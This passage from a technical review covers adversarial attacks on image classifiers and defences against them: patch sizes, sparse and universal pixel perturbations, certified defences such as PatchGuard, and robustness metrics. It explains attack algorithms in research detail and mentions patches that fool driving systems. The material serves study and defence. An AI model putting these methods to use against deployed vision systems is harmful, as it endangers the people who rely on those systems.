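| New | Random | Chosen class | Held-out, one surrogate | 5.0% | 0–3% | Croce and colleagues |
| New | Random | Chosen class | Held-out, three surrogates | 5.0% | 0.3–11% | *ImageNet-Patch* |
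| New | Fixed centre | Hide all objects | One detector, known | 5.8% | 95% | Pavlitskaya and colleagues |
| New | Random | Hide all objects | One detector, known | 5.8% | 74% | Pavlitskaya and colleagues |

Each of these rows records how often a patch of a chosen size succeeded, not the minimum area needed, and a better optimiser might do as well with a smaller patch. For example, Karmon and colleagues read 10% from the toaster graph, but Croce and colleagues later got higher success rates with half that area when the patch had to fool only one known network.

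Not knowing the network is the attacker's greatest difficulty. A targeted universal patch needs to cover about 5% of the image when the network is known. On an unknown network, a patch of that size almost always fails, and none of these experiments establishes an area that would reliably succeed. Making one patch work on every image has a smaller effect. Croce and colleagues' targeted patches covered 3.2% when made for a single image and 5.0% when made for all images at random positions, with nearly the same success.

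All the networks in the table are convolutional and date from 2022 or earlier. The 2026 driving experiments, which used a patch on a bus shelter, indicate that patches still work on vision-language models, but a roadside patch fills more of the camera image as the car approaches, so those success rates don't correspond to one fixed area. Vision transformers can relate any part of an image to any other, so there is no obvious reason why a small patch should be harmless to them, but this doesn't establish whether the patch must cover 1% or 10% of the image.

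### Why a few percent can be enough

Brown and colleagues argue that the patch works because it is more salient than any real object, and a classifier that must give one label to a picture that may contain several things learns to look for the most salient one. Karmon and colleagues questioned this. They changed attacked images step by step until the network returned to the right answer, and found that the necessary changes often lay outside the patch. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the test shows where small changes would do most to restore the right answer, and that may not be the area that contributes most to the wrong one.

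In *PatchGuard* (2020), Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues measured the patch's contribution more directly. A convolutional network first computes local features, each from an area of the image called its receptive field, and then averages them. In ResNet-50, a receptive field spans 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the whole image, so a patch anywhere can affect nearly every feature. Xiang and colleagues computed a separate prediction from each local feature. On ImageNet, a patch covering 3% of the image raised the share of wrong local predictions from 59.9% to 84.4%. It also gave the wrong class extremely large scores at some features, and these scores dominated the average. The network's final prediction was wrong on 99.9% of the images.

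These large scores fit the salience explanation. They also suggest a defence that limits how many features a patch can reach and stops a few extreme scores from deciding the result.

### How a defender can prove that no patch works

A certificate against patches must hold for every patch up to a stated size, whatever it contains and wherever it lies. One simple method is to classify many narrow strips of the image separately and choose the class with the most votes. If the image is 299 pixels wide and a 25-pixel-wide strip starts at every column, wrapping around at the edge, there are 299 strips. A patch 42 pixels wide, which covers 2% of the image, touches at most 42 + 25 − 1 = 66 of them. The patch can change each of those votes from the right class to a wrong one, which reduces the lead by two. If the right class leads by more than 132 votes, no such patch can change the result. De-randomised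 smoothing, an earlier defence that Xiang and colleagues compare with their own, uses this kind of vote.

*PatchGuard* uses small receptive fields too, but it replaces plain voting with a method called robust masking. The network still computes evidence for every class at every local feature, with negative values set to zero. The defence then does the following:

1. Window: work out how many neighbouring features the largest allowed patch could affect.
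2. Search: for each class, find the window of that size with the most evidence for the class.
3. Mask: delete the evidence in that window and add up the rest.
4. Decide: output the class with the highest remaining total.

In a simple example, a patch can affect only one of six features in a row. The evidence for "cat" is (4, 3, 3, 2, 3, 3), and the evidence for "dog" is (1, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1). If the attacker raises the "dog" evidence at one feature to 100, plain averaging gives "dog". Masking deletes the 100, which leaves a total of at most 5 for "dog".

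The proof has to cover every possible attack, including those that create only weak evidence for a wrong class. Let t be the wrong class's evidence outside the patch's window and e the evidence the attacker creates inside it. The defence deletes the window with the most evidence, which removes at least e, so at most t remains, whether the attacker creates strong or weak evidence.

In the worst case for the correct class, the attacker erases all its evidence in the patch's window and the defence then deletes the strongest evidence that remains. In the example, this leaves cat with at least 18 − 4 − 3 = 11, while dog can get at most 5, so the image is certified. For a real image, the defender checks every combination of window and wrong class, and certifies the image only if they all pass.

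The number of affected features explains why certificates weaken as patches grow. If the patch has sides of p pixels, each receptive field has sides of r pixels and neighbouring fields are s pixels apart, the window needs sides of

$$w = \left\lceil \frac{p+r-1}{s} \right\rceil$$

features, where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose a 224-pixel image has 26 by 26 features with r = 17 and s = 8. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels can then affect a window of 6 by 6 features, 5% of the total. A patch of 96 by 96 can affect 14 by 14, or 29%. The proof may subtract two such windows from the right class's evidence, so for the larger patch it can discard more than half of the features.

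Xiang and colleagues tested coverages of 1% to 3% on ImageNet and on ImageNette, a subset with ten classes. The certified accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly with a certificate:

| Dataset | Accuracy on normal images | Certified at 1% | Certified at 2% | Certified at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, 10 classes | 95% | 89.0% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 54–55% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |

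On ImageNet, de-randomised smoothing certified 11.2% of images against a patch covering 3% of the image, so *PatchGuard* was a clear improvement. Its certified accuracy was still low, and small receptive fields also lower accuracy on normal images. On CIFAR-10, the best version of *PatchGuard* certified 57.7% of images against a patch covering 2.4%. McCoyd and colleagues also chose patches of 5 by 5 pixels for their defence, to match other work on certificates. These patches cover 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image and 3.2% of a digit image.

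Masking works only if the rest of the picture contains enough evidence to identify the object, which may explain the gap between the two datasets. Even without an attack, 59.9% of ResNet-50's local predictions were wrong on ImageNet, compared with 15.3% on ImageNette. A small piece of an image is often enough to distinguish ImageNette's ten dissimilar classes, but telling apart a hundred breeds of dog usually takes more.

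On ImageNet, with patches covering 3% of the image, the defended network labelled about 34% of the images correctly but without a certificate, and some of those would probably still withstand any real attack. The certificates hold even if the attacker computes a new patch for every image, so they also cover universal patches. The network probably does better than the certificates guarantee against an attacker who has only one patch for all images.

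### Raising an alarm instead

McCoyd and colleagues' defence works with any classifier that can handle partly hidden images, and it may return no answer. To protect an image of a digit against 5 × 5 pixel patches, it slides a 7 × 7 grey square across the image and classifies the result at each of 22 × 22 positions. Because the square is two pixels wider and taller than the patch, it hides the patch completely in at least nine positions, which form a 3 × 3 block, so the attacker can't influence those nine predictions.

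The defence looks for 3 × 3 blocks in which all nine predictions agree. If all such blocks give the same label, it outputs that label, and if they give different labels, it raises an alarm. If every block gives the right label before an attack, the block that hides the patch will still give that label afterwards, and any block that the attacker makes agree on another label will trigger the alarm. The attacker can therefore cause an alarm but can't get a wrong label accepted.

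This guarantee is weaker than *PatchGuard*'s, which recovers the right label. An attacker who only wants to stop a system from working may just need to trigger constant alarms. The method also needs 484 classifications per image, and some normal images trigger an alarm because the network makes a consistent mistake when part of the digit is hidden. McCoyd and colleagues reduce these false alarms by averaging the confidence in each block and ignoring the lowest of the nine values.

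Adversarial training against faint changes offers less protection. In *ImageNet-Patch*, three networks trained this way almost never output the target class, but their accuracy still fell by 13 to 16 percentage points. The precomputed patches are also a lenient test. With patches covering 5% of the image, undefended networks that had not been used to create the patches kept an accuracy of 41% to 54%. Xiang and colleagues computed patches specifically for the network they attacked, and these made it fail almost every time while covering only 3% of the image. *ImageNet-Patch* describes its benchmark as a quick first check, to be followed by attacks computed for the specific network being tested.

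### When the patch hides the object

If a patch covers the whole object, a person cannot identify the object either. A wrong answer is then not evidence of a weakness in the network, and a defence can recover the label only by guessing from the background.

The size at which a patch starts to hide the object in a photograph depends on the patch's position. Objects are often near the centre. On a 224-pixel-square image, a randomly placed square patch covers the central pixel 8% of the time if its sides are 50 pixels long, and 55% of the time if they are 96. Once its sides reach 113 pixels, about 25% of the image's area, it covers the centre wherever it is placed. The disguised toaster patch is well above that size, at an estimated 35% of the image.

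Targeted attacks suffer less from this problem, because covering a dog would not by itself lead a network to label the picture "toaster". Large patches can still be a problem, though, because many of Karmon and colleagues' universal patches contained fur, eyes or the rough outline of the target class. If such a patch fills a third of the picture, the target class may be a reasonable description of what the picture now shows.

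The appropriate control therefore depends on the attack. For a targeted patch, it is an ordinary picture of the target at the same size, as in Brown and colleagues' test with the toaster. For an untargeted patch or an attack on a detector, it is a neutral patch in the same place, such as Pavlitskaya and colleagues' white square. If an adversarial patch makes a network fail on 90% of images and a white square of the same size makes it fail on 70%, the pattern adds at most 20 percentage points to the failure rate. A neutral frame at the edge of the picture would cause few failures, so if an adversarial frame there produced the same 90%, the pattern would account for almost all of it.

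## How few scattered pixels are enough

Changing about 100 well-chosen, scattered pixels in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph is usually enough to fool an undefended network on that photograph. A universal attack that changes about 2,500 pixels, or 5% of the image, fools some networks on more than 90% of photographs. A sparse perturbation can still be larger overall than a faint one that changes every pixel.

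### Why choosing the pixels is hard

With an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget, an attacker can improve a perturbation gradually by adjusting every pixel a little. With an ℓ0 budget, the attacker must also choose which pixels to change, and a 32 by 32 image has about 5 × 10⁴¹ different sets of 20 pixels. For a linear classifier, the attacker can choose the pixels with the largest effects on the score, because each pixel affects it independently. In a deep network, the pixels' effects depend on each other, and finding the smallest set that changes the predicted class is NP-hard.

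Under an ℓ0 budget, the projection step of projected gradient descent deletes the entire change to any pixel that falls just outside the budget, so the search can settle early on a poor set of pixels. Zhong and Liu (2024) write in *Sparse-PGD* that this method is very likely to get trapped in local maxima.

The most common relaxation replaces the ℓ0 norm with the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. In a linear model, the perturbation with the smallest ℓ1 norm is sparse because it changes only the input value with the largest weight, but this may push that value outside the valid range. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) reports that an ℓ1 version of DeepFool fooled VGG-16 on almost every image by changing 0.037% of the pixels, about 19 per image, but clipping the values to the valid range cut the fooling rate to 13%.

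SparseFool keeps values within the allowed range as it computes the perturbation. Like DeepFool, it repeatedly approximates the nearby decision boundary by a flat surface. To reach that surface, it changes the value with the largest weight as far as necessary or allowed, then moves on to the next largest if needed. Suppose the score has to fall by 1.1, three values have weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and none can change by more than 1. The plain ℓ1 solution changes only the first value, by 1.375, which exceeds the limit. SparseFool changes the first value by 1 and the second by 0.6, which lowers the score by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1.

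Sparse-PGD instead separates the choice of pixels from the size of the changes:

$$\delta = r \odot m$$

Here r holds a possible change for every pixel, the mask m is 1 at the chosen pixels and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. The attacker updates r with ordinary gradient steps. To choose the mask, the attacker gives each pixel a continuous score, improves the scores by gradient ascent and selects the k highest-scoring pixels. If the selection stays the same for three steps and the attack still fails, the attacker resets the scores to random values. One version of the attack updates r only at the selected pixels. Another updates it everywhere, so that a pixel selected later already has a useful change.

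### Pixels chosen for one image

SparseFool fooled four ImageNet networks on all 4,000 test images. The median share of changed pixels ranged from 0.14% on Inception-v3 to 0.29% on DenseNet-161, roughly 90 to 150 pixels. As a control, Modas and colleagues set the same number of randomly chosen values in each colour channel to 0 or 255. This fooled the networks on only 9.6% to 18.2% of the images, so the choice of pixels matters a great deal.

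SparseFool doesn't find the smallest possible set of pixels. The one-pixel attack, an earlier method, uses evolutionary search and needs no gradients. Modas and colleagues ran it on 100 images per network, letting it change more pixels until it succeeded. On two CIFAR-10 networks, it needed one or two of the 1,024 pixels (0.15% and 0.2%), while SparseFool needed 11 to 13. But on MNIST, the one-pixel attack needed 9.4% of the pixels and SparseFool needed 1.7%. The one-pixel attack took 100 to 310 seconds per image, compared with less than a second for SparseFool, and was too slow to test on ImageNet.

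Sparse-PGD reduced an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.9% to zero by changing 20 pixels, or 2.0% of each image. Zhong and Liu combined Sparse-PGD with Croce and colleagues' random search to attack four networks adversarially trained against small ℓ∞ changes. The accuracy of these networks was 84.6–92.4% before the attack and 5.3–6.7% under it.

The best network that Zhong and Liu trained on sparse perturbations kept 61.7% accuracy. Used alone, the two versions of Sparse-PGD lowered its accuracy only to 81.7% and 84.6%, while random search lowered it to 61.8%. Gradients were therefore a poor guide to which pixels to change on this network, and testing with gradients alone would have overestimated its robustness by about 20 percentage points.

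### One set of pixels for every photograph

A universal attacker has to pick pixels that work across images with different contents. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, by Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, adds a pixel limit to Khrulkov and Oseledets's method of disturbing a hidden layer:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\sum_j \|J(x_j)\,\delta\|_q^q \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p = 1,\;\; \|\delta\|_0 \le k$$

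J(x) is again the layer's Jacobian for image x. The attack solves this approximately by truncated power iteration:

1. Forward: multiply each image's J by δ to predict the change in the hidden layer.
2. Back: keep the sign of each entry, raise its absolute value to the power q − 1, multiply by the transpose of J and add up the results over all images.
3. Truncate: keep the k entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
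4. Rescale: bring δ back to norm 1. With p = ∞, which the experiments use throughout, this replaces every remaining entry by its sign.

If step 2 gives (0.9, −0.2, 0.5, −0.7) and k is 2, truncation leaves (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7) and rescaling gives (1, 0, 0, −1). Finally, the attacker multiplies δ by the largest change allowed per pixel.

Truncated power iteration is guaranteed to converge only when it starts close to a good solution, but this attack starts from random values. The algorithm therefore begins with a larger k and lowers it in stages, so that it can compare many pixels before the limit becomes tight. If k starts at ten times its target and there are ten reductions, the first divides k by 10^0.1, or about 1.26.

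Kuvshinova and colleagues computed each perturbation from 256 ImageNet images without labels. They used another 5,000 to select the hidden layer, q and the size of the pixel blocks, which took 765 GPU hours for nine networks, and tested on the remaining validation images. The sparse perturbations changed 5% of the pixels by up to the full range. The dense ones came from the original singular-vector method with an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255. The fooling rates were:

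| Network | Sparse, single pixels | Sparse, 4 × 4 blocks | Sparse, 8 × 8 blocks | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 89.5% | 94.8% | 76.8% | 35.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 89.9% | 94.6% | 83.5% | 50.1% |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 94.0% | 94.4% | 84.1% | 36.4% |
| DenseNet-161 | 89.1% | 78.5% | 64.8% | 34.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 85.0% | 22.4% | 77.7% | 27.9% |
| ViT (transformer) | 52.5% | 15.4% | 14.5% | 26.0% |
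| DeiT (transformer) | 43.4% | 22.4% | 15.6% | 31.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 37.1% | 30.0% | 22.9% | 34.4% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 15.2% | 13.1% | 13.3% | 13.5% |

Clustering the pixels into blocks hurt the attack most on the two transformers. The perturbation for ViT forms a grid along the borders between the network's image squares. Blocks can't follow these lines the way single pixels can, which may explain the drop from 52.5% to 15.4%. On the three ResNets, small blocks worked slightly better than single pixels. Kuvshinova and colleagues tuned the other settings only for each network's best block size, so the remaining columns probably understate how well blocks can work. The 22.4% on Inception-v3, between two much higher values, seems to result from unsuitable settings.

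In another experiment, they lowered the number of pixels until the sparse attack succeeded only about as often as the dense one. The sparse attack then needed 0.27% of the pixels on ResNet-152, 0.37% on ResNet-101, 0.50% on DenseNet-161 and 0.56% on Inception-v3. On ResNet-101, this means a fixed pattern of about 190 pixels fools the network on roughly half of all photographs. These four networks are among the easiest for the sparse attack to fool, so the figures don't carry over to the transformers or EfficientNets.

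### Fewer pixels, but a larger change

The 5% perturbations are much larger than the dense ones in ℓ2 norm. If each uses its full limit, the ratio of their norms is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.05}\times 1}{10/255} \approx 5.7$$

The real ratio is somewhat lower because clipping limits the changes. Adding 1 to a pixel value always gives 1 after clipping, and subtracting 1 always gives 0. If the original values are spread evenly over the range, the ratio falls to about 3.3. The published algorithm also leaves unclear whether k counts pixels or separate colour values. If it counts colour values, the ratio could be as low as 3.3 before clipping and 1.9 after. The sparse perturbation is still larger, so its higher fooling rates don't show that changing a few pixels is a more efficient attack.

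The dense attack was also weak because it had only 256 images; the 2016 algorithm, with 10,000 images and the same limit on the perturbation, reached 84.0% on ResNet-152. The sparse attack has the clearest advantage when the attacker has few images and doesn't need to keep the changes faint.

The experiment with fewer pixels compares sparse and dense perturbations more fairly, because their fooling rates are about equal. The sparse perturbations have 1.3 to 1.9 times the ℓ2 norm of the dense ones before clipping, and probably about the same ℓ2 norm after clipping. Their ℓ1 norm is at most 14% as large, so which kind of perturbation is smaller depends on the norm used.

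Kuvshinova and colleagues' tables include no test with random pixels. Modas and colleagues' random control fooled ResNet-101 on 13.2% of images at about SparseFool's coverage of 0.23%. The optimised universal pattern reached a fooling rate of about 50% at 0.37% coverage, so its arrangement clearly matters at low coverage. At 5% coverage, random extreme pixels might also fool a network on many images, so noise may account for part of the 94.8% fooling rate on ResNet-152.

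*A Black-box Adversarial Attack Strategy with Adjustable Sparsity and Generalizability* (Ghosh, Mullick and colleagues, 2020) gives better evidence that a universal perturbation can be both sparse and faint. Its perturbation changed 5,000 of 50,176 pixels by at most 10 on a 0–255 scale, and had about a third of the ℓ2 norm of a dense one with the same limit. It fooled VGG-16 on 66% of the images and GoogLeNet on 60%, compared with 78.3% and 78.9% for the dense 2016 algorithm.

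DEceit, the attack by Ghosh and colleagues, needs only the network's predicted labels. It stores each candidate perturbation as a list of pixel positions and colour changes, so the number of pixels stays fixed during the search. To create a new candidate, it adds a scaled difference between two candidates to a third and averages the result with the candidate it may replace. The new candidate replaces the old one if it changes the labels of at least as many images. Ghosh and colleagues also tried fewer pixels but allowed larger colour changes, up to 20 for 1,000 pixels, 30 for 100 and 128 for 10. Because both limits changed, those results don't isolate the effect of the pixel count.

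Attacks on single images may not need the full range either. When Modas and colleagues limited how far each value could move, the number of pixels SparseFool had to change on ResNet-101 hardly varied for any limit above about 25. This test used 100 images and a new perturbation for each, so it doesn't show whether universal attacks need the full range.

Spiking neural networks process discrete pulses, each either present or absent, so the magnitude of a change is not an issue. *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports consistently high success for sparse universal perturbations on three datasets. These perturbations were larger than those made for single inputs, which changed an average of between 0.002% and 0.06% of the input.

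### Pixels picked at random

How much does an attacker lose by having no choice of pixels? Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, drew a random subset of pixel values for each image and let projected gradient descent change only those. If the attacker may change d of n values within an ℓp budget ε, they found that success depends almost entirely on one number:

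$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{d}{n}\right)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

For an ℓ∞ budget, q is 1, so an attacker who can change only a tenth of the values needs ten times the budget. For an ℓ2 budget, q is 2, so the attacker needs √10 (about 3.2) times the budget.

The formula follows from a linear classifier. With a budget of ε, the attacker can shift the score w·x + b by at most ε times the ℓq norm of the weights on the input values it can change. The q-th power of that norm is a sum of |wᵢ|^q, and d weights chosen at random from n contribute d/n of the full sum on average. Taking the q-th root gives the factor (d/n)^(1/q). More generally, V can be any random d-dimensional subspace, as Godfrey and colleagues confirmed on MNIST for the ℓ2 norm.

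They tested a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images, with 16 gradient steps per attack. For each d, they plotted the network's error rate against the budget. The curves were far apart, but rescaling the budget by the formula made them nearly coincide. Attack success dropped substantially only when the attacker could change less than about 10% of the values.

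The ℓ1 norm is an exception. For this norm, q is infinite, so the formula predicts that d makes no difference. In a linear model, the best ℓ1 attack uses only the largest available weight, and a small random subset often misses the model's largest weights. Accordingly, the curves did not line up for small d.

The formula can be used to estimate roughly how much choosing pixels well helps. Under the formula, changing 0.27% to 0.56% of the values by their full range is equivalent to a dense budget of 0.7/255 to 1.4/255. Kuvshinova and colleagues' pixels did as well as a dense perturbation at 10/255, so they were about 7 to 14 times as effective as the formula predicts for random pixels. In a linear model with normally distributed weights, picking the largest weights would account for a factor of about four. The estimate is crude because the formula comes from attacks on single images, and full-range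 changes go far beyond the region where a network is roughly linear.

As with patches, the share of pixels an attack must change depends on resolution. SparseFool needed to change more than 1% of the pixels on CIFAR-10 (around 12) but about 0.2% on ImageNet (more than 90). *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) finds a similar pattern for the size of the change. On one dataset, raising the resolution from 64 to 400 pixels per side cut the mean squared change per pixel by a factor of 15 for untargeted attacks. The total ℓ2 norm still rose by a factor of about 1.6 because the image had 39 times as many pixels.

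### Transfer to other networks

Kuvshinova and colleagues tested each universal perturbation on the other eight networks, cropping or padding it where the input sizes differed. These are some of the fooling rates, with each perturbation's own network included:

| Computed for | DenseNet-161 | ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 | ViT | EfficientNet-B0 | EfficientNet-B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 89.1% | 68.9% | 55.3% | 17.3% | 15.3% | 8.9% |
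| ResNet-152 | 84.4% | 94.8% | 60.4% | 29.6% | 22.1% | 10.2% |
| Inception-v3 | 93.9% | 95.9% | 85.0% | 58.3% | 35.9% | 14.7% |
| ViT | 77.3% | 97.2% | 63.7% | 52.5% | 22.1% | 10.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 78.5% | 77.4% | 41.6% | 27.8% | 37.1% | 9.4% |

How often a perturbation succeeds depends more on the target network than on the network used to compute it. Inception-v3's perturbation fools ViT more often than ViT's own does, and ViT's perturbation fools ResNet-152 far more often than it fools ViT. Inception-v3's perturbation transfers best on average, fooling the other eight networks 66% of the time, although Kuvshinova and colleagues describe perturbations from transformers and EfficientNets as the most transferable. In the text, they also give a rate of at least 24% for transfer from EfficientNets, but their published table contains rates as low as 9.4%.

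Perturbations computed on other networks also fail on EfficientNet-B3, which makes it less likely that it resists only because its gradients are hard to use. The high attack success rates on ResNet-152 could partly reflect a general weakness to extreme pixels. A control with random perturbations would show whether they do.

Sparse perturbations computed for single images usually transfer poorly. SparseFool's perturbations fooled other ImageNet networks on 8% to 28% of images. In *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack*, He, Wang and colleagues (2021) attribute this to overfitting to the attacked network, and instead train a generator on the whole ImageNet training set. For each new image, the generator outputs a mask and a set of changes, much like the two parts in Sparse-PGD. When they trained a separate generator for each image, the fooling rate on the attacked network, Inception-v3, rose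 from 61% to 87%, but the rate on ResNet-50 fell from 64% to 44%.

He and colleagues also varied the coverage. The first four rows limit each change to 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, and the last allows the full range:

| Coverage | Inception-v3 (attacked) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39.3% | 99.1% | 86.8% | 90.5% | 76.8% |
| 27.5% | 97.8% | 70.9% | 75.8% | 54.3% |
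| 14.5% | 87.7% | 45.3% | 50.4% | 29.0% |
| 8.0% | 71.4% | 32.8% | 36.0% | 20.6% |
| 0.46%, full range | 61.2% | 63.8% | 85.9% | 46.2% |

When each pixel changes only faintly, reducing coverage lowers transfer to other networks faster than it lowers success on the attacked network. But the full-range perturbation transfers better than the one with 8.0% coverage, despite changing only about one-seventeenth as many pixels. Its ℓ2 norm can be six times as large, so larger changes can make up for fewer pixels. Targeted transfer remained poor even at full range, with success rates of at most 10.4% for the class "bubble" and 0.4% for "vulture".

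### Removing and detecting the pixels

A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, gave mixed results against isolated extreme pixels in Kuvshinova and colleagues' tests. A 3 × 3 filter lowered the fooling rate on EfficientNet-B0 from 37.1% to 17.3% but raised it on DenseNet-161 from 89.1% to 95.3%. The increase is hard to explain, because a filter of that size should delete nearly every isolated pixel. Larger filters blur the image and cause mistakes of their own.

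A defender can also try to detect the attack. *USAD* (2026), a statistical detector, kept false alarms within its set limit. Its detection power, the probability of raising an alarm when an attack is present, was 1.000 in nearly all tests against Sparse-PGD with 10 to 100 changed pixels. To avoid such a detector, an attacker may therefore have to give up some of the contrast that makes a few pixels so effective.

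## Measuring robustness under norm limits

The ℓ∞ attack that weighted four MNIST networks equally fooled at least one of them on more than 99.9% of the images. Its average success rate across the four networks was 80.7%, and it fooled all four at once on 48.2% of the images. All three figures are correct, so a claim about robustness has to state which one it uses, along with the norm, the budget and the attack.

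### Limits on joint success

If a perturbation fools network i on a share pᵢ of the images, the joint success rate over K networks always satisfies

$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_{i=1}^{K}(1-p_i)\Big)\;\le\;p_{\text{joint}}\;\le\;\min_i\,p_i$$

The upper limit holds because an image that fools every network also fools the most resistant one. The lower limit comes from the images that at least one network still labels correctly. Their share is largest when no two networks label the same image correctly, and it then equals the sum of the networks' accuracies, where network i has accuracy 1 − pᵢ.

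The averaged attack left networks A to D with accuracies of 1.05%, 0.07%, 41.10% and 35.03%. These add up to 77.25%, so the joint success rate, the share of inputs that all four networks misclassified, had to be at least 22.8%. It could not exceed 58.9%, the success rate against network C. If the networks' correct answers had been independent of each other, the joint rate would have been the product of the four success rates, 37.8%. Wang and colleagues measured a joint rate of 48.17%.

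The difference of about ten percentage points means that the attack tended to fail on the same images for different networks. On 51.83% of the images, at least one network was correct, and A and B can account for at most 1.12 points of that. C and D must therefore both have been correct on 24% to 25% of the images, compared with 14% if their results were independent. C withstood the perturbation on about 70% of the images where D did, but on only 41% of all images.

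The pattern is the same for the other norms and for the min-max attack:

| Attack on the four MNIST networks | Lower limit | If independent | Measured | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, ℓ0 budget of 30 | 77.7% | 79.2% | 84.0% | 88.7% |
| Averaging, ℓ1 budget of 20 | 50.9% | 57.9% | 69.3% | 78.5% |
| Averaging, ℓ2 budget of 3.0 | 52.3% | 58.7% | 69.1% | 73.7% |
| Averaging, ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 | 22.8% | 37.8% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
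| Min-max, ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 | 84.0% | 84.8% | 90.2% | 92.6% |

One likely reason is that some digits, such as those drawn in bold strokes, are hard to attack on any network. The search for a perturbation may also work poorly on certain images and so fail against several networks. The success rates alone can't separate these causes.

If each network's failure rate is held fixed, this overlap in failures helps the attacker, because more images fool every network. A defender who combines several networks would prefer them to withstand the attack on different images. Measuring each network separately doesn't show whether they do.

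### Accuracy at a budget, or the budget for an error rate

Robustness is usually reported as accuracy at a fixed budget. An evaluator chooses ε, computes the strongest perturbation possible within it and measures the network's accuracy on perturbed images. The alternative is to choose an error rate r and look for the smallest budget at which a perturbation reaches it. For a universal perturbation ξ this budget is

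$$\varepsilon_{\text{uni}}(r)=\min\Big\{\varepsilon:\;\max_{\|\xi\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Pr\big[\text{wrong label for }x+\xi\big]\ge r\Big\}$$

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, used this measure with r = 75%. They found the budget by binary search on the pixel scale from 0 to 255. If an attack at the current ε reached the error rate, they searched the lower half of the interval next, and otherwise the upper half. Ten rounds narrow the interval to about 0.25. On CIFAR-10, each round ran a full attack of 200 gradient steps. The step size started at about a tenth of ε and shrank by 2.5% each step, so that the perturbation could cross the allowed range early and settle later.

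Accuracy at a fixed budget and the smallest budget that produces a chosen error rate are both points on the same curve of error rate against budget. Accuracy at a fixed budget can't show which of two networks is more robust if the budget is so large that both drop to 0%, or so small that both keep nearly all their accuracy. The smallest budget avoids this problem, but it describes only one point on the curve. A network that needs a larger budget than another to reach 75% errors may need a smaller one to reach 20%, which could matter more in practice.

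The error rate at a given budget and the smallest budget that reaches a given error rate both depend on the attack. On CIFAR-10, Mummadi and colleagues needed a budget of 14.9 to make an undefended ResNet20 wrong on 75% of the images. Shafahi and colleagues made an undefended WideResNet wrong on 90.8% with a budget of 8, so its smallest budget for 75% must be below 8. The ResNet20 may be about twice as robust, or the attack on it may have been weaker. Running the same attack on both networks would show which explanation is right.

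### Several norms at once

A budget in one norm has no fixed equivalent in another. For a perturbation of n values,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 values, so a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03 can have an ℓ2 norm anywhere from 0.03 to 1.66, depending on how many values it changes. A sparse perturbation can therefore be larger than a dense one in one norm and smaller in the other. The min-max attack on the MNIST networks had a joint success rate of 95.3% in ℓ2 and 90.2% in ℓ∞, but slightly different limits could have reversed the order, so these rates aren't evidence that the networks are weaker in ℓ2.

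An evaluator can instead allow the attacker to use any of several norms, each with its own budget. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, used ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets of 0.03, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10. Each budget allows some perturbations that the others don't. A change of 0.03 to every value exceeds the ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits, while a change of 0.5 to a single value satisfies both but is about 17 times the ℓ∞ limit. A network counts as correct on an image only if it withstands every allowed perturbation, so its accuracy can't exceed its lowest accuracy for any one norm.

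Adversarial training with perturbations limited in one norm gives only partial protection in the others. Wang and colleagues trained two MNIST networks with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.2, ℓ2 perturbations of up to 2.0, or both. The table gives accuracy under each attack and under whichever of the two was stronger on each image:

| Training | Fully connected: ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Stronger | LeNet: ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Stronger |
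|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.7% | 13.9% | 0.9% | 17.9% | 39.3% | 17.6% |
| ℓ∞ only | 77.7% | 69.2% | 66.3% | 93.8% | 79.0% | 78.8% |
| ℓ2 only | 70.0% | 81.7% | 69.1% | 85.8% | 87.3% | 84.1% |
| Both, averaged | 75.1% | 79.0% | 72.2% | 89.0% | 85.6% | 84.3% |
| Both, min-max | 76.0% | 79.2% | 73.4% | 89.2% | 86.0% | 84.8% |

Testing only with ℓ∞ attacks overstates the robustness of the LeNet trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations. Its accuracy fell from 93.8% under those attacks to 78.8% when the attacker could also use ℓ2. Training on both norms helped, but min-max weighting added only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points over averaging. Adding a term that pushes the gradients of the two attacks towards a right angle helped more, improving the averaged version by 1.1 to 1.9 points. All these networks labelled at least 98% of unperturbed digits correctly, so clean accuracy hardly distinguishes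 them.

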